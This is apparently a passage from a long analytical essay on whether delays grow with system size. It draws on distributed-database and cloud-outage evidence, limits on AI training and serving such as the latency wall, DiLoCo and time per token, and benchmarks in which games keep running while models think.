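The Java application shows the risk of extrapolating. The first measurements, with up to 800 users, suggested that throughput would rise until there were 12,000 users. Heavier tests then revealed a bottleneck that had not affected the earlier data, and the estimate fell to 2,000. An extrapolation from today's networks to a planet-sized machine could be wrong by a much larger factor. Throughput would peak at a smaller size if there were a hidden bottleneck, or at a larger one if the system were redesigned.

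The universal scalability law is the best support in this area for the premise that delay grows with size. The time per job is the time one machine needs divided by the relative throughput, and for very large N it grows in proportion to N. But β depends heavily on the task. Gunther lists parallel text search and read-only queries among the tasks where both α and β can be zero. He lists online reservation systems among the worst cases, because their parts constantly change shared data.

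*Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) states that almost nobody except Gunther has studied what happens beyond the peak. Gunther sees little point in describing that region in detail, because engineers should improve a system that has reached it. A system can also avoid the region by using fewer of its parts. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025) applies Gunther's formula to tasks where extra robots eventually lower performance, as part of a method for dividing a swarm among several tasks. Similarly, a superintelligence with a million processors and a task on which performance peaks at seven could assign seven processors to that task and the rest to other work.

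### Waiting for the slowest server

Even a well-designed server is occasionally slow, perhaps because it is tidying its storage, sharing a processor with another program or running at reduced speed to avoid overheating. This matters little when a request needs one server. When it needs many, the chance that at least one of them is slow is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

where q is the chance that any one server is slow and N is the number of servers. The formula assumes that servers are slow independently of one another. Google engineers illustrated it in 2013 with servers that usually answer in 10 milliseconds but take a second or more once in every 100 requests. A request that needs 100 of these servers takes more than a second 63% of the time. If only one answer in 10,000 is slow but a request needs 2,000 servers, nearly one request in five is slow.

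They also published measurements from a real Google service that sends each request to a very large number of servers.

| Answers received | Half of requests finish within | 99% of requests finish within |
|---|---|---|
| From one server chosen at random | 1 ms | 10 ms |
| From 95% of the servers | 12 ms | 70 ms |
| From all the servers | 40 ms | 140 ms |

In the slowest 1% of cases, then, waiting for the last 5% of the servers doubles the delay.

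One remedy is to send a duplicate request to another server that holds the same data, and use whichever answer comes first. Google tested this by reading 1,000 items spread over 100 servers. Without duplicates, one read in a thousand took longer than 1,800 milliseconds. When the program sent a duplicate for any request still unanswered after 10 milliseconds, that figure fell to 74 milliseconds, and the number of requests rose by only 2%.

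Another version puts the request in two servers' queues almost at once, and whichever server starts first cancels the other's copy. In a test on a mostly idle cluster, one read in a thousand took longer than 61 milliseconds with this method, compared with 98 milliseconds without it, and disk use rose by less than 1%. Duplicates help only if the second server is likely to be faster. If every server holding the data is overloaded, they add to the load.

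Another, simpler remedy in Google's search systems is to occasionally return results once enough of the servers have answered, without waiting for the rest. The systems also leave out extras such as spelling corrections if they are late. The engineers consider good results delivered quickly better for the user than the best results delivered slowly. They estimate that any particular server has less than a one in a thousand chance of holding the best result, and the most important documents have copies on several servers.

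A search engine that works like this acts before integrating all its data, which makes it a direct counterexample to the premise of full integration. It is also a very large system that people have used for years, while the layered minds in the physics literature are only theoretical. However, it sometimes misses results. If the best results were spread evenly across the servers and had no copies, ignoring 5% of the servers would lose the best result for about one query in twenty. That is tolerable for someone looking for a soup recipe, but a doctor checking a patient's allergies should wait for every server to respond.

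### Consistency, availability and latency

Large services keep copies of their data in several places to survive the loss of a building and answer nearby users quickly, but these copies can differ. The CAP theorem, which Takahashi used in his argument against copying an agent to many sites, concerns three properties. Consistency means that the copies behave like a single copy, so a read always returns the latest completed change. Availability means that every working machine answers every request. Partition tolerance means that the system still meets its guarantees when a network failure splits it into groups that can't exchange messages.

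Two copies of a bank balance, one in Lisbon and one in Oslo, illustrate the main idea of the proof. Suppose the link between them fails, a customer in Lisbon withdraws money, and someone in Oslo then asks for the balance. The Oslo machine can give the old figure, which is inconsistent, or give no answer until the link returns, which makes it unavailable. No program can avoid this choice, because information about the withdrawal can't reach Oslo while the link is down.

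The theorem restricts a system only while its network is split. When the links work, the system can be both consistent and available. People often summarise the theorem as "choose two of the three properties", which makes the restriction sound permanent.

PACELC, a later extension of the CAP theorem, also covers the times when the network is not partitioned. The letters stand for "if there is a partition (P), choose availability (A) or consistency (C); else (E), choose latency (L) or consistency (C)". Even in a perfect network, a change takes time to reach distant copies, so a system must either wait for them to update, which slows it down, or sometimes give out-of-date answers.

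Designers can adjust this balance by choosing how many copies each write waits for and how many each read consults. With three copies, if every write waits for two and every read consults two, each read includes at least one copy with the latest change. If writes and reads each wait for only one copy, both are faster, but a read may miss the change. In tests on Cassandra, a database that Facebook built, the first kind of read could take at least four times as long as the second.

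Google's Spanner database is designed to favour consistency. It divides its data into groups and normally keeps several copies of each. A change counts only when a majority of the copies in its group have accepted it, so one slow copy does not hold it up. Spanner also gives every change a time stamp. Because no clock is perfect, its clocks report a range that is sure to contain the true time. Spanner completes a change only when its time stamp is certainly in the past.

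Google published measurements of Spanner in 2012. In a test with data centres less than a millisecond apart, the agreement procedure took about 9 milliseconds and the wait for the clocks about 5. The mean time for a change was 17 milliseconds when it involved one group, 43 for 50 groups, 71 for 100 and 151 for 200. Google's advertising system kept five copies of its data on the east and west coasts of the United States. In one day it made 21.5 billion reads, averaging 8.7 milliseconds each. Changes took 72 milliseconds at a single site and 103 across several.

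A tenth of a second is too long for firing an airbag but short enough for a driver's decisions. Computers spread across a continent can therefore keep their data consistent quickly enough for many tasks, at least when a decision needs only a few rounds of agreement.

When the network splits, any group of Spanner's copies without a majority becomes unavailable. This seldom happens, because Google runs its own worldwide network and each data centre typically has at least three independent fibre connections to it. In 2017 Google reported that Spanner was available to its internal users more than 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Network problems caused fewer than 8% of incidents and none of the large outages.

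Spanner can also give fast answers that agree with one another. A program can ask for the data as they stood at a past moment, and any copy that has received every change up to that moment can answer without consulting the others. The answers are slightly out of date, but they all describe the same moment, which is often enough for coherent action. Engineers can also set a future time for every copy to switch to a new data format, and the copies then change together without exchanging messages at that moment. Two distant regions of a large mind could similarly carry out a plan on an agreed date.

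Amazon built its Dynamo database for services such as its shopping cart. By default, Dynamo let copies disagree for a while and reconciled them later. Tolerating disagreement helped when DynamoDB, a more recent Amazon database, failed in the company's Northern Virginia region late on 19 October 2025. According to the *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, customers who also kept copies in other regions could keep using them, though changes took a long time to travel to and from Virginia. Engineers restored the database's network addresses in Virginia after about two and a half hours, and the copies caught up within seven more minutes.

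Whether a superintelligence could work this way depends on whether it can undo its mistakes. If two parts of a shop's system sell the same last kettle, the shop can refund one buyer. But if two parts of a system each close a different one of a town's two bridges for repair, because their records show that the other will stay open, an ambulance may be unable to cross the river before they reconcile those records. A designer could require the parts to agree before actions like closing a bridge and let them do everything else alone.

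### Congestion and cascades in 2025 and 2026

The DynamoDB failure began when a program acted on stale information. Three independent programs kept the database's internet addresses up to date by applying a series of plans. One of them checked that its plan was newer than the current one, but was then unusually delayed. By the time it applied the plan, a newer one was already in place, and the program overwrote it. Another program then deleted the old plan as out of date, which removed every address for the database in that region. The automatic system could not repair this, so engineers had to intervene.

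The next stage came close to the kind of paralysis in which a system always restarts before it finishes. AWS rents out servers through a service called EC2, whose management software must regularly renew a "lease" on each physical machine. Many leases expired while the database was down. When it came back at 2:25 a.m., there were so many to renew that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The software was busy but made no progress until engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the management servers at 4:14 a.m. By 5:28 a.m. every machine had a lease again.

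Even so, only part of the system was stuck. Customers could not start new servers, but those already running were unaffected because they did not need a manager's permission to continue. Later that morning, another part of AWS acted too readily. Automatic checks ran on new servers whose network settings had not fully arrived. The results switched between "healthy" and "unhealthy", and the system repeatedly removed working equipment from service. Engineers eventually turned off the automatic removal.

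In a Microsoft failure in November 2026, load spread from machine to machine. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that Exchange Online, the company's email service, was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes. A hidden defect made processes on the network's gateway servers compete for a lock until the servers stopped responding. According to Microsoft's Charles Lamanna in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, while the company's load tests had concentrated on machines with fewer. The defect was similar to the memcached lock but had much worse results.

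About 15 hours before the outage, the Teams messaging service moved its traffic onto these gateways, and an unrelated fault had already put nearly 14% of their capacity out of action. Losing 14% of the machines gives each of the others about 16% more work. If they had been 80% busy, they would now be 93% busy, and the mean time in the simple queue would rise from 5 to 14 service times. Lamanna said the gateways had enough spare capacity that this loss alone would have done no harm. But together with the extra traffic it triggered the defect, and as servers failed, their traffic moved to the remaining ones and overloaded those too. At the worst point, the failures affected more than 80% of the servers. A cybersecurity expert quoted in Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026) notes that restarting the servers was not enough, because they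 became unresponsive again when traffic returned.

Other networks have failed because they spread changes too fast. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, had two outages in late 2025, lasting about two hours and ten minutes and about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company had sent a configuration change to data centres in hundreds of cities at once just before each outage. The company now plans to release such changes in stages. A network that keeps all its parts identical can spread a mistake as quickly as an improvement, so a careful designer may want changes to reach some parts later than others.

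Failures like these are not rare. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker that recorded 18 major outages at four large providers between January and 10 November 2026, and 62 since the start of 2020. Many have little to do with coordination. Of the three 2026 incidents the tracker lists for Microsoft's Azure cloud, two involved power or cooling and one was a software or automation failure. Small changes can also have large effects outside the big cloud companies. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that a routine router replacement overloaded a system at the US aviation authority on 13 November and led to the longest nationwide halt to departures in 25 years.

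These cases are good evidence that a large system can be late or temporarily paralysed, but weak evidence that size must eventually cause this. News reports cover outages, not the billions of requests that succeed on an ordinary day. In the cases where load spread, the immediate causes were too little spare capacity, too many retries and no barrier between groups of machines, all of which engineers can change.

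### How far a reasoning system resembles a web service

Web services have an easier task than a reasoning system in that most of their requests are unrelated to each other. Google's advertising database kept each customer's records together where possible. More than 100 million of its directories, which typically held one customer each, were stored in one piece, and only about 6,000 were split. Almost every operation could therefore take place in one group of machines.

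The steps of an argument often depend on earlier ones. If a system took a thousand steps in a row and consulted every server at each one, at the 40 milliseconds typical of Google's service, it would need about 40 seconds. On one server, at 1 millisecond a step, it would need about one second. A reasoning system would therefore be faster if it kept each line of thought in one place and consulted the rest of the network only occasionally. AI clusters are a better test of how well this works, because their chips have to exchange results far more often than web servers do.

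A reasoning system may also find it harder to tell what it can ignore. A search engine can estimate from millions of past queries how much its results suffer when it leaves out a few servers. A system working on a new problem has no such record, and a missing fact might change its whole conclusion rather than remove one item from a list. However, many plans need only rough agreement between the system's parts, whereas web services often need exact agreement about a balance or a booking.

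The measurements also provide little evidence about the quality of decisions. They record how soon an answer arrived and whether the copies matched, and a system can do well on both while making bad decisions.

The recoveries at AWS and Microsoft depended on engineers who were outside the overloaded systems and could limit their work. A superintelligence without outside help would need something similar, such as a small controller with its own reserved capacity and the authority to discard work when queues grow too long. The controller would not need access to the system's vast data, only to the length of each queue, which is a single number.

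## AI training and serving across many chips and sites

Unlike most web servers, the chips that run one large neural network must exchange results constantly. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers that represent the token by large tables of parameters.

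Training repeats a procedure called the training step many thousands or millions of times. In each step, the network tries to predict each next token in a batch of text. The chips then work backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to improve the predictions. They adjust the parameters, and the next step uses the adjusted values, so it can't start until the current one finishes. A single chip would take thousands of years to complete the largest training runs, so engineers divide each step among tens of thousands of chips.

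### How engineers divide a network

*Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an article by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, describes four ways to divide the work.

| Division | What each chip or group of chips holds | What it sends | When it sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By data | A copy of the network and a share of the batch | Its gradient | Once per step |
| By layer | A few layers | Its results for each token | Whenever a token moves on to the next group |
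| Within layers | A piece of each table of parameters | Its part of each result | After every one or two multiplications |
| By expert | Some of the alternative sub-networks ("experts") in each layer | The numbers for each token, to its expert and back | In every layer |

Engineers usually combine these methods. For Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, its developers made 64 copies of the network, divided each copy into eight groups of layers and spread each layer over eight chips, using 4,096 chips in all.

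Dividing by data requires few but large messages, because each copy of the model receives about two numbers per parameter at every step. Dividing by layer leaves chips idle, because the last group can't start until the first tokens reach it. If a whole batch went through eight groups in one piece, each group would be idle seven-eighths of the time. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces that follow one another reduces the idle time to 18%, and newer schedules can eliminate it. Chips that share a layer wait for one another most often, so engineers keep them close together on the fastest links.

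Ordinary training is an example of full integration, because every chip contributes to every step and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished.

### Deriving the latency wall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a training run could be if it had to finish within three months. They modelled a simplified network with only the large multiplications, which account for most of the work, and wrote a program that searches for the fastest way to divide those multiplications among a given number of chips.

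With Nvidia's H100 chips, adding hardware allowed proportionally larger training runs up to about 2 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations. Beyond that, the chips spent more and more of their time moving data. Past about 2 × 10³¹ operations, a run could not finish in three months with any number of chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph called this second limit the "latency wall".

Efficiency falls because smaller pieces of work need more data movement for each operation. Multiplying two tables with d rows and d columns takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers to or from memory. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter. Faster chips can make this worse. The older A100 stayed efficient up to 3 × 10²⁸ operations, slightly further than the H100, because Nvidia had sped up arithmetic more than memory and links.

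Epoch AI derives the latency wall in a few steps:

1. Each layer has two multiplications, and training goes through the layers forwards and then backwards, so a network with 120 layers needs 480 multiplications in a row. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, however many chips share it. A training step therefore takes at least 4.3 milliseconds.
2. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, enough for 1.8 billion such steps.
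3. At 4 million tokens per step, the network can learn from 7.2 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. A common rule for efficient training calls for 20 tokens per parameter, so the network can have about 360 trillion parameters.
5. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 1.6 × 10³¹ operations in total.

As a formula, the largest number of parameters is

(training time × batch size) / (80 × layers × latency)

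Doubling the training time or the batch size makes the largest possible training run four times bigger, measured in total operations. Halving the latency or the number of layers has the same effect. The size of the run depends on the square of these inputs, which also magnifies any error in them, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

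Two proposed ways past this limit need no new hardware. Developers could use larger batches, or networks with fewer but wider layers. Larger batches help by making the gradient more accurate, but the benefit shrinks once the gradient is accurate enough, at a point researchers call the critical batch size. *Power Lines* (2025) uses a definition in which a run at this size needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps.

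### The forecast two years later

When the forecast appeared, the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch AI expected developers to reach 2 × 10²⁸ in about three years. As of mid-2026, the largest run Epoch AI listed was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, a fortieth of that threshold. Companies rarely publish these figures, and Epoch AI labels several of its estimates "speculative", so larger runs may well exist. As far as outsiders can tell, the forecast hasn't been tested yet.

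The growth of these runs seems to have slowed for other reasons. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies ran short of chips and found cheaper ways to improve their models than continuing to scale up initial training.

The predicted fall in training efficiency may be tested around 2028. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, and that one in Wisconsin would be able to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the Wisconsin site could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ in three months, just short of the scale at which efficiency was predicted to fall.

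Several of the assumptions already look too strict. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, and could last a full year by around 2029. A run four times as long would raise the limit sixteenfold.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that Nvidia's fastest links connected only eight H100s at a time, but the company's later Blackwell racks connect 72 chips this way. They calculated that if such links joined every chip, efficient training could reach 4 × 10²⁹ operations, or 5 × 10³¹ if every latency were also cut to a tenth. Such a cut would be difficult because latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware since 2017.

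The largest uncertainty is the critical batch size. Days before the forecast came out, Zhang and colleagues published a formula in which the critical batch size grows with nearly the square root of the number of training tokens. When Epoch AI used this formula in its model, efficiency started to fall at 3 × 10³⁰ operations instead of 2 × 10²⁸. For the 7.2 × 10¹⁵ tokens in the derivation, the formula gives a batch of about 500 million tokens instead of 4 million, but no one has tested it on a run anywhere near that large.

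Later work supports the general pattern but hasn't settled the theory. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also attributes most of the growth in critical batch size to longer training. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the original theory of critical batch size no longer fits how developers train models. Any fixed way of training has a latency wall, but nobody knows where it is to within a factor of a hundred.

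### Training that communicates rarely

The derivation also assumes that the chips synchronise at every step. DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication" training), a method introduced in 2023, does not require this. Each of several groups of chips, called learners, starts with a copy of the same network and trains it on different text for many steps without communicating with the others. The learners then average the changes in their parameters since the start of those steps. An optimiser uses this average to update the shared network, from which every learner continues.

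If the learners synchronise every hundred steps, they send about a hundredth as much data in total, but they send it all at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, spreads out the traffic by dividing the model into fragments and synchronising them at different steps. Learners can keep training while the data is being sent.

Synchronising less often makes training over long distances much easier. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters must be trained on 8 trillion tokens in three months, in batches of 4 million tokens, which allows 3.9 seconds per step. At two bytes per number, each copy of the network would need to receive about 3.3 terabits per second if the copies synchronised at every step, as in ordinary training. Synchronising every hundred steps reduces the average to 33 gigabits per second. Signal delay is a smaller problem, since a round trip through 4,800 km of fibre takes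 only 48 milliseconds.

Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DiLoCoX*, trained a model with 107 billion parameters over links of one gigabit per second. They report negligible harm to the model's learning and a speed 357 times that of training with ordinary synchronisation over the same slow links. Their system was not necessarily faster than a normal data centre.

Learners in these systems still had to wait for the slowest one at each synchronisation. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, removes this wait. A central program updates the network with whatever fragments have arrived, and a learner that falls behind or fails receives the missed updates when it returns. The team relates its design to the CAP theorem, because the design keeps training available by letting the learners' copies of the network differ.

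The team trained a model with 5 billion parameters while simulating 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, or more than two failures a minute across all the chips. Ordinary training, even with a system for continuing without the broken chips, spent 58% of its time on useful work, compared with 88% for eight decoupled learners. The resulting models scored almost the same on tests of text (69.7 for ordinary training and 69.8 for the decoupled learners) and images (59.4 and 58.6). The decoupled learners also used about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

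In another experiment, the team directly tested whether a system has to wait for all its parts. The eight learners ran on two generations of chips, and the slowest was at least 18% behind the fastest.

| When the central program updates the network | Useful time | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all eight learners report | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| As soon as one learner reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
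| After one learner reports and a short grace period | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Acting on the first report alone made the model much worse, especially with images. A short grace period recovered nearly all of the lost quality without adding idle time, because the learners kept computing while the program waited. So stopping the wait early can work very well, but only if someone chooses the right moment.

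These results come from models with at most 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that most studies of DiLoCo measured how well the model predicts text and paid little attention to its skills after further training. More encouragingly, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes experiments in which DiLoCo did better as models grew and sometimes beat ordinary training. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes synchronisation further, so that the copies never have to become identical as long as their differences stay small.

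Large companies already train AI models across several sites. Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra in multiple data centres, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and Epoch AI says the same of Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a single 10-gigawatt training run could be spread over 23 sites along 4,800 km of fibre. The largest models trained over the ordinary internet used about a thousandth of the computation of leading models, according to another Epoch AI estimate.

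DiLoCo lets more learners train on more text in the same time, much like using a larger batch, so the benefit depends on how much each extra learner adds. It doesn't shorten the waits within layers that cause the latency wall.

### What sets the time per token

A trained model acts by producing text, including commands to other programs, a stage engineers call serving. Whether it meets a deadline depends more on its speed at this stage than on how long it took to train. The model first processes the whole input, handling many tokens in parallel. It then writes one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. A longer answer therefore takes longer, however many chips are available.

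To write each token, the chips must read from memory all the parameters the model uses. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives memory bandwidth divided by model size as a simple upper limit on the speed for one user. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes 4 gigabytes. A phone that reads 77 gigabytes per second can therefore write at most 19 tokens per second, and current high-end phones achieve about that.

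Several chips can read different parts of the model at the same time, but they then have to combine their results in every layer. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a formula for the total time, in which the reading time is inversely proportional to the number of chips and the communication time grows with the square root of that number. The table applies the formula to Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, on H100 chips, ignoring that the model doesn't fit on a single chip.

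| Chips | Reading memory | Communication | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 ms | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 ms | 20 ms | 51 |

The last row overstates the delay, because engineers would connect that many chips in a better pattern. Still, the table shows delay growing in a real AI system. Beyond 26 chips, adding more makes each token take longer to generate. An operator with 1,000 chips can avoid this by running 38 copies of the model on 26 chips each.

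Larger models are slower even with the best number of chips. Erdil's rule of thumb is that the time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and it fits older measurements well. Google's PaLM models took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. By this rule, the 360-trillion-parameter model at the latency wall would write about three tokens per second on H100s, slightly slower than a person reads. Such a model would be slow but not paralysed. To be this slow, a model would have to be extremely large and use all its parameters for every token, whereas models divided into experts use only some of them.

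Distance between chips is a bigger problem for serving than for training. In Erdil's model, the chips running Llama 3 70B exchange results 320 times per token. If the two halves of every layer were 1,000 km apart, each exchange would take at least 5 milliseconds and each token at least 1.6 seconds. Putting the first 40 layers at one site and the rest at the other would require only one trip each way per token, or 10 milliseconds. Keeping a whole copy of the model at each site would avoid that delay too. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) argues that designers of serving hardware should prioritise the latency of links over their bandwidth.

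A small, fast model can also speed up a large, slow one. In speculative decoding, the small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. The rejection rule guarantees that the text has the same probabilities as if the large model had written all of it, so quality doesn't drop. Erdil estimates that this raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a similar cost.

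### Speed against cost

Once a chip has read the parameters, it can use them for many requests at once, which is called batching. By Erdil's simplest formula, an H100 can serve about 300 requests together before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. In practice, larger batches start to slow each user down before that point, because each request adds its own data to read and send.

Serving one user at a time costs much more per token than serving many at once. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates that an A100 running a model with 7 billion parameters can write about 145 tokens per second for one user, while its arithmetic units could handle around 10,000 per second in total. Companies therefore accept slower answers for each user so they can serve more users. The paper gives the usual target for interactive services as 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 to 20 tokens per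 second. The first token of a chat is expected within half a second to two seconds.

People can read only four to seven tokens per second, according to *SiFAR* (2026), so a chatbot gains little from writing faster than that. An AI agent gains much more, because it may write thousands of tokens before it acts. In 2024, the fastest Nvidia-based services that Erdil considered wrote about 150 tokens per second with Llama 3 70B and 400 with Llama 3 8B. At 150 tokens per second, an agent would need a little over two minutes to write 20,000 tokens of reasoning. At 15 tokens per second, it would need 22 minutes, which is too long to respond to a missile fired between Islamabad and Delhi.

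Much of today's delay is thus a commercial choice. An operator who wanted faster decisions could use smaller batches, compress the model or buy chips that keep the parameters in fast memory next to the arithmetic units. Demand from agents is already changing what companies buy. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to serve agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. The capacity to serve agents is a measure of total work, not of how fast one agent thinks.

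### How much a model can read before it answers

A model's context is the text it can use directly while writing. For every token in the context, the chips store intermediate results, known as the KV cache, and read them again to generate each new token. In Llama 3 70B, the cache takes up about a third of a megabyte per token. If a model of this design accepted a context of a million tokens, the cache would need 328 gigabytes, more than twice as much memory as the parameters.

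The wait before the first token grows even faster, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. By Erdil's formulas, 26 H100s running at 70% of their maximum speed would take about 1.5 seconds to process 100,000 tokens, 80 seconds for a million and two hours for ten million. Newer designs can avoid much of this growth. A report dated 8 September 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page, found that the delay grew with the square of the context length for GPT-5.6 but nearly in proportion to it for Claude 5.

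Even so, a million tokens is only about 4 megabytes of English text, and an exabyte is 250 billion times that. No current model could read vast data in full before each decision. Developers instead use retrieval, where a search program finds a few relevant passages and adds them to the context. The search also adds to the wait for the first token, and the model can miss a fact that the search did not find. A system that relies on retrieval faces the difficulty behind the frame problem, which is knowing what to look for, but it does not have to wait to read everything.

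### Slow learning and slow acting

A model can also draw on data it read long before. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters trains on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.6 terabytes of text. It stores what it retains in 140 gigabytes of parameters, which 26 H100s can read in 1.6 milliseconds. The model loses most of the detail, but it can apply general lessons from all that text to every token it writes. Because the slow work of integrating the data happens once, during training, the model doesn't have to repeat it before each action.

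Training also needs much more network bandwidth than serving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which training across separate groups of chips needs 13.1 megabytes per second between the groups, while serving needs about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 150 times less. The figures rest on rough guesses, but the paper uses the gap to propose limiting the links between groups so that training would be much slower but trained models could still run. A superintelligence with poor connections between its sites might similarly learn slowly but still act quickly.

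The disadvantage of learning in advance is that the information goes out of date. A model that finished training six months ago has no information about later events unless its context includes it. This matters little for arithmetic or grammar, but a lot for share prices. If a system had to train on each day's data before it could do a task, slow training would delay its actions. But current systems keep answering with their old parameters while a new version trains.

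## Experiments in which the world keeps moving while the AI thinks

Most tests of AI agents pause the environment until the model replies, so a slow model can score as well as a fast one. If the environment keeps changing while the model thinks, the answer takes effect in whatever situation exists when it arrives. Running the same task both ways shows how much harm the delay does.

Researchers mostly use simple video games for these tests. A game can run at any speed, and its rules determine what happens when nobody presses a button.

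### How a safe move becomes a fatal one

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Snake, a game in which the player steers a snake towards food and away from obstacles.

1. Observation: at move 201 the snake is heading down, and the model receives a description of the board. A left turn would be safe.
2. Inference: the model takes 824 milliseconds to choose "left".
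3. Change in the world: the game makes a move every 667 milliseconds. It has no new command yet, so the snake goes down one more square.
4. Action on stale information: the snake turns left from a square the model had not planned for, and hits a deadly decoy at move 203.

The model chose correctly for the board it saw. If it had answered 160 milliseconds sooner, the snake would have turned in time.

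Pan and colleagues distinguish a model's response latency, 824 milliseconds in this case, from action age, their term for the time between the observation and the moment the action takes effect. Action age therefore includes any wait for the game's next move. If the model saw the board at the start of a move, its action was about 1.3 seconds old when it took effect.

The model could also have survived without answering faster, by working out which square the snake would reach by the time the answer arrived and choosing a turn for that square. This works when the change is predictable, but it is much harder when an opponent or a random event decides what happens next.

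### RealtimeBench: the same games paused and running

Pan and colleagues released RealtimeBench in October 2026. It has 180 tasks in six types of game: Mario, Snake, Tetris, Temple (a running game with barriers), River (a flying and shooting game) and Bird (a bird flaps through gaps between pipes). The models read a text description of the game and choose from a list of legal actions, so they don't lose time or make mistakes reading a screen. While a model computes, its previous command stays in effect.

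Of the 30 tasks in each type, developers can use ten to learn from failures and ten to check whether a change helps. The other ten are for the final test. A model's score is its furthest progress as a percentage of a target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake or 260 lines in Tetris, capped at 100. The overall score gives the six types equal weight. Starting positions, instructions and legal actions are the same whether the game is paused or running.

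The main comparison is between GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, and Jev, a commercial model that took about half a second. According to *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), Jev receives a question and a description of a situation, and returns a rating, a probability or one of several fixed options instead of text.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
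|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 |
| Temple | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 |
| River | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| Bird | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.5 | 28.3 | 13.5 |

GPT-6.1-sol won five of the six game types when the games paused while it thought, but when they kept running it averaged 1.51 against Jev's 13.51. Its score was 97% lower in the live games, while Jev's was about half as high. In live Snake, it ate roughly one piece of food per ten games. In Tetris, it typically took 31 seconds to answer, while pieces fell one row every 200 to 450 milliseconds. On a standard 20-row board, at least three pieces would have landed before a typical reply. GPT-6.1-sol ran at medium reasoning effort, so it might have done better at a lower setting.

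Bird is the exception for Jev, which did about equally well there whether the game was paused or live. In that game, each answer is a schedule of flaps, which the bird keeps following while the model computes. Pan and colleagues suggest this as the reason but didn't test it separately. If they are right, a slow system can reduce the harm from delay by sending a short plan instead of a single command.

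Answering quickly was not enough to score well. Open-Jev-2B answered slightly faster than Jev but scored only 1.65, hardly better than GPT-6.1-sol. The best of the 13 models, StartLux 27B, took 0.82 seconds per response and scored 16.62.

### How much quality to give up for speed

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the best compromise between speed and quality. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and varied how many bits each model used for its numbers. Fewer bits make a model faster but less accurate. Their method uses 4 bits in the layers that tolerate low precision best and 8 bits in the rest.

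Their first test, HFTBench, simulates fast share trading with real prices for Nvidia and Amazon from 5 August 2024. Each agent starts with $10,000. When the gap between buying and selling prices is wide enough, the agents decide whether to trade, and those that answer sooner get better prices.

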